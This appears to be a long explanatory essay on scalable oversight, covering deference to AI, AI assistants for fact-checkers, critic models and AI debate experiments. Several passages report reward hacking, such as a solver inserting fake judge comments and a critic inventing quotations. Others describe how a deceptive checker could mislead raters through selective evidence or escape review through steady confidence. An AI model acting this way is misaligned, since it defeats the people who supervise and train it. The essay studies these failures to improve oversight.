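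Hiding the model's answer may not stop raters from deferring to it if they can guess what it is. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator judging whether a powerful model's claim to be aligned is true. The evaluator knows what the model's answer will be, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is so often right about other things. They call this an implicit consultancy effect, after *consultancy*, a setup in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer.

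### The case for deferring

The two experiments fit a much larger body of research on people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of just over 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

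Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and the overall loss wasn't clear in the ones from 2022 and 2023. But the same team has since found a loss with generative AI too, in an analysis of 420 papers, nearly all of them new (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some of the underlying figures may be wrong. Results also varied widely between experiments, and were better where people and AI divided the work.

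Someone who needs an answer today should therefore usually take the stronger model's answer as it is. A hospital or law firm that makes its staff review every answer from such a model may be paying for worse decisions. However, these averages don't show how many of the AI's mistakes people caught.

### An adviser that chooses its own answer

Deference is also a demanding baseline for any new method of supervision. Researchers often compare such methods with consultancy, in which a judge hears from an adviser. In the usual version, the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, so a judge who always believes a model that is right 75% of the time scores 75%. A method that gets judges to 70% is therefore 20 points better than deference in the usual version, but 5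 points worse than deference in open consultancy.

Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI, since a chatbot normally gives the answer it favours. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also compares consultancy to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as a baseline. They knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser in which a method of supervision had beaten it. Researchers have begun to avoid the handicap of making a model argue for a false answer, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does in a test of debate.

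A harder version of open consultancy would also train the adviser to be as convincing as possible, a step Recchia and colleagues didn't take. This is closer to what RLHF does to a model, and I expect deference to become most dangerous here, because the adviser may learn to choose whichever answer is easier to make convincing.

I agree that a new method should be compared with open consultancy. But if the verdicts will be used for training, researchers should report accuracy separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, because total accuracy can hide how many of the model's mistakes people caught.

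### Raters and newer models

Recchia and colleagues note that they tested two simple methods on questions with only two options, and that expert judges, or lay judges on easier questions, might have resisted the bias better. The models, GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4, are also out of date. Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with a leading model from 2026.

The closest thing to a repeat is *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The study collected answers from more than 420 laypeople to questions about general knowledge, long documents and possible deception. On the 952 questions in the main test, the laypeople's majority answer was right 50% of the time and the model's answer 69% of the time. One rule for combining the two automated "answer if you know, otherwise defer" by using the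 people's answer only when they were confident and the model wasn't, and the model's answer otherwise. It scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, and a difference that small could well be chance.

The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule could have gained almost nine points. The rule gained so little because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the questions about deception, its confidence did not help identify its wrong answers.

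Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the model's own score. On questions the model got right, it rose by 17 points. On those the model got wrong, it rose by only 5 points, which may have been chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

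## AI assistants for human fact-checkers

Withholding an assistant's suggestion prevents raters from simply accepting it. Jain and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, compared ways of helping lay raters decide whether a chatbot's sentence was true. Some raters saw an AI checker's verdict, some saw only what the checker had found on the web, and some got no help.

The 1,918 sentences came from answers Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical example, about nitrogen and phosphorus in green lakes, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The researchers hired raters through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, describes the design as a sandwich, with expert fact-checkers above the AI.

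### Confidence from 50 attempts

The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate people who had written careful fact-checks. The model splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they show and gives a verdict. A sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate. Software confirms that the quotations match the search results word for word, much as WebGPT's quote command did.

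The checker examines each sentence 50 times, writing a report each time, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may search and reason differently on each attempt. Software discards badly formatted reports, which leaves about 33 on average. The majority verdict becomes the AI's verdict, and the share of reports that agree with it becomes the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 reports call a sentence accurate, the AI's verdict is "accurate" and its confidence is 0.61.

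Agreement between the AI's reports was a fairly good guide to accuracy, since the AI was right more often when they agreed. But agreement only measures consistency, so a checker that makes the same mistake in every report will still have a confidence of 1.

### Giving people the doubtful sentences

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for single raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of about five raters. A developer who had to choose between the raters and the AI should have chosen the AI.

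People did better on the sentences that the AI found difficult. On the 280 where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore let people decide those 280 and accepted the AI's verdict on the other 1,638, where it was right about 92% of the time. The totals, rebuilt from the published percentages, are:

| Who decides the 280 doubtful sentences | Right on the 280 | Right on the other 1,638 | Overall accuracy |
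|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 169 | 1,513 | 87.7% |
| People without help | 200 | 1,513 | 89.3% |
| People shown search results and quotations | 237 | 1,513 | 91.2% |

The published figure for the last row is 91.3%, and the difference is due to rounding. People looked at only 15% of the sentences, but the number of mistakes fell from 236 to about 168. That is unusually good, because in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

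The gain from 89.3% to 91.3% probably overstates the value of the evidence. To get enough votes on each sentence, the researchers opened the last experiment to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its raters had more practice than the unaided ones. They also chose the 0.62 threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences. But combining people and AI also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds below 0.74.

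### A verdict or something to check

A cleaner comparison comes from ten separate groups of raters, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the checker's report. These figures are for single raters on the 280 doubtful sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
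| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 71.3% here is a coincidence. It describes single raters when the AI was right, whereas the earlier 71.3% was a majority vote on all 280 sentences. The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Search results and quotations were the only help that clearly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Reasoning with verdicts helped most when the AI was right but did the most harm when it was wrong. The AI was wrong about roughly 111 of these sentences. At the rates in the table, a rater without help would judge 68 of them correctly, a rater with the search results and quotations 71, and a rater who also saw the reasoning and verdicts 50.

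The raters in the last row had the same kind of evidence as those in the row above, so a lack of material doesn't explain their mistakes. They probably relied on the AI's verdict instead of judging the evidence themselves. A rater who sees "inaccurate" and a tidy explanation can agree without opening a source, or can read the quotations looking for confirmation, while a rater who has only the quotations must decide what they show. The AI may also have found the right page but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, in which case the page is still useful to a person.

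Wrong verdicts had no statistically clear effect when shown alone, but they did statistically clear harm when shown with a confidence score. On-screen warnings that the AI could be misleading didn't prevent the problem. In a further test, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy, but those who saw wrong verdicts with reasoning still did worse than those without help. Laziness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

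If the table's rates held elsewhere, showing a single rater the AI's verdicts would be the best option only when the AI was right about 74% to 76% of the time. Below that range, raters would do better with evidence alone, and above it the AI alone would do better than a single rater with either kind of help. Real rates would vary with the sentences being checked, since people also find some easier than others, but verdicts seem to help most when the AI is usually right, which is also when a developer least needs the rater.

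Two other forms of assistance helped little. With one of them, raters saw the search results without the selected quotations. They scored 68.7%, which was not clearly different from the score of raters with no help, and they took longer per sentence than any other group. So the AI's selection of quotations seems to have been an important part of the benefit.

In the other condition, "AI Debate", raters saw two complete reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. They scored 64.9%, with no clear benefit when the AI was right and no clear harm when it was wrong. The two reports didn't reply to each other, and together they were twice as long as any other form of help. Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides, and raters may have ignored the reports. The result is therefore weak evidence about debates in which each side can attack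 the other's mistakes.

### What changed with practice

Evidence no longer helped raters in a later wave of experiments. By then, raters from the same pool had done more fact-checking, and single unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Practice is the obvious explanation, although weaker raters may also have dropped out.

On the 280 doubtful sentences, unaided raters now scored 74.1%. Search results and quotations no longer gave them a clear advantage. Those who saw the full report with verdicts and a confidence score did worse than raters without help, at 70.0%. Sending the doubtful sentences to people still paid off, and the overall accuracies, using majority votes, were:

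| Help for practised raters | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Full report with verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

A novice may not know what to search for, so a few good quotations help them get started. A practised rater can find the pages those quotations come from alone, so the assistant mainly adds its opinion. If a developer tests an assistant on new raters and keeps using it for a year, it could therefore stop helping them as they gain experience, or begin to do harm if it gives verdicts.

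### Who chose the labels and the evidence

All of these scores depend on human reference labels. Three raters from a pool trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the majority set the label. The researchers reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate. Still, expert-written answer keys can contain errors, so differences of one or two points call for caution. A false claim repeated across the web could also mislead the labellers, the AI and the lay raters in the same way, and the study would count all of them as right.

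The search results and quotations were less neutral than they sound, because the AI wrote the search queries and chose the quotations. The researchers also displayed the report that a reward model scored highest among those that agreed with the AI's majority verdict. So even raters who never saw the verdict were reading evidence from a report that had reached it. These raters still scored 64.0% when the AI was wrong, which is encouraging, but nobody had trained this AI to mislead them.

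A deceptive assistant could do much more damage with genuine quotations. For the abscess question, it could quote the accurate page about small abscesses and leave out the surgical society's guideline, and every quotation would pass the software's test. Withholding the verdict removes one way of influencing the rater, but the assistant can still influence the rater a great deal by choosing the evidence. Jain and colleagues mention the risk that AI raters might learn to sabotage the process, but they did not test a deceptive assistant.

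Using the AI's confidence to choose which sentences people see creates a more basic weakness. The AI made about 125 of its 236 mistakes on sentences where it was confident, and no person reviewed those sentences. A deceptive checker that could return the same false verdict every time wouldn't need clever quotations, because its confidence would be 1 and the sentence would never reach a rater.

Other projects also let AI decide what people review. For *Counsel* (2026), a collection of human verdicts on AI judges, annotators reviewed only agents' work in which a judge had flagged at least one error. This saves a lot of labour and shows how often the flags are right, but it can't show how many errors the judges missed in unflagged work. A developer could partly fill this gap by having people check a random sample of the confident or unflagged cases, preferably with no evidence from the AI. With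 the DeepMind checker, 100 such sentences would contain about eight mistakes. A sample of that size is enough to notice if the checker has become much worse, but not to correct its verdicts one by one.

### Critics that point to a mistake

An assistant can also give raters a specific objection to examine. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on computer code. A useful comment quotes a line and explains what is wrong with it. For example, CriticGPT pointed out that a program meant to keep users inside one folder could also let them into another folder with a similar name. A programmer can test that claim directly, so it is easier to check than an unexplained verdict that the program is unsafe.

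Contractors were paid to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them, so the researchers would know which bugs were there. CriticGPT then caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. When ChatGPT had made the mistakes itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

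CriticGPT also invented bugs. Reviewers who started from its comments could delete the bad ones and add their own. The combined critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone but contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it claimed to find a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly poorly. The gap suggests that the first raters had missed many real faults. However, the first group included only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and its critiques may have persuaded some raters of faults that weren't there. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on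 the assisted ratings produced a better model.

The case for critics is strongest if judging an objection is much easier than answering the original question. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) provides some evidence that it is. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, judged only 16% of the weaker model's answers correct but agreed with 95% of its verdicts on critiques. Both figures rely on GPT-5.4's judgment, and the two models may share mistakes. Agreement would also be high if most of the critiques were easy to classify.

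AI critics can find problems that expert reviewers miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals and judged 82% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Adding more AI critics therefore brings fewer new objections than adding more people.

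### Assisted raters on safety tasks

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the assistant. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up to the fact-checking study, found a marked shift toward such deference. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about topics such as unsafe actions by AI agents, deception, bias and facts.

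Without help, a vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. People also complemented each of the two models tested better than the other model did, because the two models more often made the same mistakes.

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason, and raters did not see its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller tasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second, but the people became much worse at correcting the AI:

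| Assistance | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong, without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller tasks from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

When the AI was right, assisted people did 7 to 12 points better, and this gain hid the loss in the overall figures. The researchers didn't establish that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

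People did not choose carefully when offered several answers. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The assistant could also have less information than the model it was helping to check. On factual questions, Sonnet suggested answers without searching the web, and people's accuracy fell by 26 points. These raters received conclusions without the search results that had helped the DeepMind raters.

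Choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence didn't work reliably either. Across 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and raters, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points worse than using whichever source was more accurate. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet stated higher confidence in the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but that is often too little to show when a person should overrule the model. The problem was easier in the DeepMind case, because the rule covered one kind of task and people were clearly better on the doubtful cases.

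Rishub Jain, who led both studies, left Google DeepMind in 2026 and co-founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit with about $11 million in grants received or pledged. Sampura plans to build judges that combine people and AI, and to compare them with people alone and AI alone on a public leaderboard. Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) presents the project as a response to companies that use AI to oversee AI. Sampura hopes to later use its judges in training and monitoring leading models. A leaderboard could make progress easier to measure, but a ranking based on one group of raters may not last, since even the best assistant stopped helping the DeepMind raters after they had some practice.

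Neither kind of assistance in the 2026 study consistently withheld the AI's answers. For these tasks, Shi and colleagues suggest trying evidence without a verdict, and asking people for their own judgment before they see any advice. They want to test both on questions where the model is confident and wrong, which a rule based on its confidence may never send to a person.

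## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

A single assistant can mislead a rater through its choice of evidence, even if it never gives a verdict. Debate adds a second AI system that gains by showing the rater what the first one left out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way when their judges know less than they do. The debaters are equally capable and equally untrusted, and may be two copies of one model, so knowing who made a claim doesn't help the judge decide whether to believe it. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this research, describes the aim as reaching answers that a human fully understands, without "deferring much to the model itself".

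### Checking one branch of an argument

Two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and the judge then picks as the winner the one who gave the most true and useful information. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, telling the truth is the best way to win.

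In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two debaters argue over where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. A full answer would depend on a huge tree of points and counterpoints, including ones about beaches and weather, but the judge sees only the branch that both debaters think will decide the matter. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses because she has given up on Alaska.

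Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting prime numbers, which shows how little the judge may have to check. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left, which the judge can check.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Lower part | Upper part | Bob disputes |
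|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50 | 11 in 51–100 | upper |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75 | 5 in 76–100 | upper |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 in 76–88 | 3 in 89–100 | upper |
| 89–100 | 3 | 1 in 89–94 | 2 in 95–100 | upper |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 in 95–97 | 1 in 98–100 | upper |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 in 98 | 1 in 99–100 | upper |
| 99–100 | 1 | 1 in 99 | 0 in 100 | lower |

Alice has now claimed that 99 is prime. The judge sees that it is 9 × 11, so Alice loses. The judge has done seven additions and tested one number instead of a hundred. For a range of a billion, the debate would take about 30 rounds. If Alice had said 25 and counted honestly, Bob could not have won, because her count for every half he disputed would have been correct.

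The judge never confirms that there are 15 primes up to 50, but relies on Bob to object if doing so would win him the debate. This is still a kind of trust, but it depends on Bob wanting to win and being able to spot an error, rather than on his honesty.

In theory, debate greatly extends what a weak judge can supervise. A judge who can only check a finished solution is limited to problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the much larger class that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach that limit.

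For the abscess question, Alice might say that the scan report gives a size of six centimetres, that the guideline recommends a drain for an abscess that size, and that nothing about this patient calls for an operation. If Bob argues for an operation, he has to say which of these claims is wrong. If he says the bowel has burst, he has to point to where the scan report shows it. The rater may then need to read only two lines of the report.

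### Evidence that neither debater can fake

A debate needs some evidence the judge can see directly. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw the whole image, while a third program, the judge, saw only a few pixels. One debater named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter them. The judge identified 59% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 89% of the time. This fell to 74% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit in advance, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making that debater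 commit to one answer.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate in writing. The questions came from QuALITY, the set of short-story questions that Bowman and colleagues had used, but this time the judge couldn't read the story at all. Two debaters who had read it argued, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. In each turn they could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted the quotes so the judge knew they were exact.

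Such a *verified quote* is a small content check that doesn't depend on either speaker's honesty. WebGPT's quote command gave a similar guarantee, but there the model alone decided what to quote. Suppose a debater quotes the words "the captain never left the ship", which are in the story, but the sentence continues "said Dorn, who had watched him go". In a debate, an opponent who has read the same page can quote the rest.

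The results suggest that having an opponent mattered more to judges' accuracy than seeing quotes from the story. In consultancy, a single adviser argued for an answer chosen at random. These advisers revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%), but judges were less accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an opponent could have refuted it but didn't.

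### Debate against a single adviser

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and collected 413 sessions. Some sessions used GPT-4 in place of the human advisers. All the judges were human, and their accuracy was:

| Advisers | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The researchers estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92%, because some of the questions were faulty. Human debates were about a third shorter than human consultancies. Open consultancy, where advisers pick their own answers, would have been harder for debate to beat.

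Human consultants who had to argue for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was so bad at deception that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). With more skilled advisers, judges did better in debates and worse in consultancies. Developers would want this pattern from a method for supervising increasingly capable systems, but the evidence compares only two levels of skill.

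In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use evidence in the story that a better debater might have found. In a third of these debates, the judge stopped after one round or right after changing their mind, so nobody could answer the last argument. Each format had only about 25 mistakes, so these shares are rough.

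Earlier debates about the same kind of story had not helped the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that these debates lasted only one or two rounds and gave the judge little time with the story. Michael and colleagues attribute their better result to holding longer debates, keeping the story from the judge, and letting the judge ask questions.

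In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested language models as debaters on stories hidden from the judge. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, and making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. But the advantage over consultancy shrank when the judge could see the story. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate on mathematics, code and logic without hiding anything. Debate gave smaller gains over consultancy and wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Some of debate's early success therefore probably came from showing the judge hidden text rather than from helping the judge reason. This matters because a rater can open the surgical guideline at any time but doesn't know how to interpret it.

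### Judges who can see all the evidence

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested that harder case. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the whole solution, then judged whether the solution was right. The paper compared this setup with open consultancy, where the first model defended its own answer without a critic.

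Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected only a few more right ones. Approving fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement for training, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it.

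In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's remarks as claims to verify. In the pairs that didn't benefit, the judge treated the remarks as testimony to summarise. When the judge gpt-oss-20B heard only from the solution's author, 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts included some work of its own. With a critic present, this fell to between 16% and 31%. Adding a critic therefore made this judge more deferential, although the debate was designed to avoid deference.

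The successful judges' scores were within three points of their critics', so a judge that copied its critic's verdict would have done about as well. Checking the critic would be more useful if the critic were sometimes dishonest, but the experiment didn't test that. One message from the critic was enough to produce the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed almost no verdicts.

The two conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A developer can measure both conditions before using debate, though measuring the first requires a set of problems with known answers.

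### Judges who already have an opinion

The hidden stories were fiction, so judges had no prior opinions about them. Judges often do have prior opinions about real questions, and Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge 121 claims about the disease. GPT-4o played either two debaters or one consultant, with access to reference sources in each role. Each session lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

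| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical judges | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate, so the benefit wasn't limited to people who already accepted the scientific consensus. With mainstream judges, 23% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates. Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after a debate. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.23 after debates and 0.34 after consultancies. Always saying "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after hearing from one adviser.

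A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), involved 507 people and ten scientific subjects that few of them knew well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim in three turns of up to 100 words each.

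People's accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) before debate to 57.6% (53 of 92) afterwards. That is a clear improvement, but 53 is not clearly better than the 46 expected from tossing a coin. Debate may have done more to weaken people's false beliefs than to lead them to the right answer. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be chance.

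The AI judges show a very different picture. These are the results for models with no beliefs added by the researchers:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically clear. All the models except Gemma were far more accurate after the debate than people were, so the study's title doesn't mean that people make better judges. These models did better mostly because they already knew the answers, which left them less to learn from a debate, and some were persuaded to give up correct answers.

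The researchers tested whether AI judges could correct a mistake by instructing them to hold a false belief about the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. But the researchers also told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if they heard good enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first of these instructions, unlike a person who is actually mistaken.

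The COVID-19 study also gave AI judges personas, which matched its participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These judges did well, with 78.5% accuracy after debates. The two studies differ in their models, subjects and instructions, so it's hard to say why their results differ. A developer can't assume that a result for one AI judge will hold for another.

### Persuasion without truth

A debater is rewarded for persuading the judge, and AI systems have become very good at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Debate needs this skill to work better for true claims than for false ones, and the donation result doesn't show whether it does, because a decision to donate isn't correct or incorrect.

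The consultancies in the COVID-19 study, where one adviser argued with no opponent, give a rough measure of how much easier it is to persuade human judges of a right answer than a wrong one. Judges who started out wrong ended up right 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer, while judges who started out right ended up wrong 51% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong answer.

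Debaters arguing for the truth may have an advantage partly because they believe what they argue. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 moral and other contested questions, repeating and rewording each one, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. In debates on these questions, all four models won more often when defending the view they had expressed. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

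Another possible explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to share the debaters' views. It chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were debating. If it did share their views, a debater defending its own view would often have been defending the judge's as well. The questions also had no correct answers, so a model that sincerely believes something false would presumably have the same advantage.

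Two other findings are less encouraging. When another AI compared single arguments without knowing which matched the model's own view, it rated those against that view as clearer and more relevant. When the models could choose a side, they often abandoned their own view for one that suited the judge's described personality. If that carries over to factual questions, debaters that tailor their positions to the same judge may agree on a falsehood, leaving neither to refute it.

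The strongest test is to train a model on the judge's verdicts and see what it learns. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model decided whether to reward each solution. In one arm of the comparison, a copy of the first model criticised the solution before the judge decided, and the researchers trained the solver and critic together. They used the correct answers only for measurement, not for judging or training.

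Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. It used authoritative language, claimed that problems were flawed, and added comments written as if by the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, much as in the earlier example of a cue that spreads to false answers.

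With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, a modest gain over the 72.6% it reached without a critic, and below the 77.3% it reached when the researchers rewarded it using the answer key. The more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words or fewer. They had told it to confirm correct solutions, but this earned no reward, so training overrode the instruction. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution. A tool that verifies quotes would have exposed these, but not the critic's false claims about the problem's wording.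 Letting the solver reply to the critic helped the weakened judge, whereas the later rounds in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where no training took place, did not help.

Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit the judge by default unless designers limit them. Mathematics is also a favourable subject for debate, because a debater can usually demonstrate a clear error clearly. A 150-word limit would be a bigger problem for an objection to the statistics in a medical trial.

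### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half of the range contained Alice's mistake, because the theory assumes perfect debaters. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the mistake. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

Suppose Alice claims that an enormous number is prime. Bob runs a standard test which shows that the number has factors but doesn't reveal them, and no computer could find them in a practical amount of time. Alice splits her claim in two, saying that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one, and Alice doesn't need to know either. He has to guess each time she splits the range. If there is only one factor in the range, he has about one chance in a thousand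 of still being in the part that contains it after ten rounds.

Here Bob could show the judge the test, but in most subjects he would have nothing like it. Alice might use 200 small inferences about trial data, each of which looks sound, to argue against draining the abscess. Bob, who has seen thousands of similar cases, may be sure that her conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the bad inference. If the judge asks him to name it and he can't, the judge will side with Alice.

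Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different set of rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Bob, now the *estimator*, no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives each one a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
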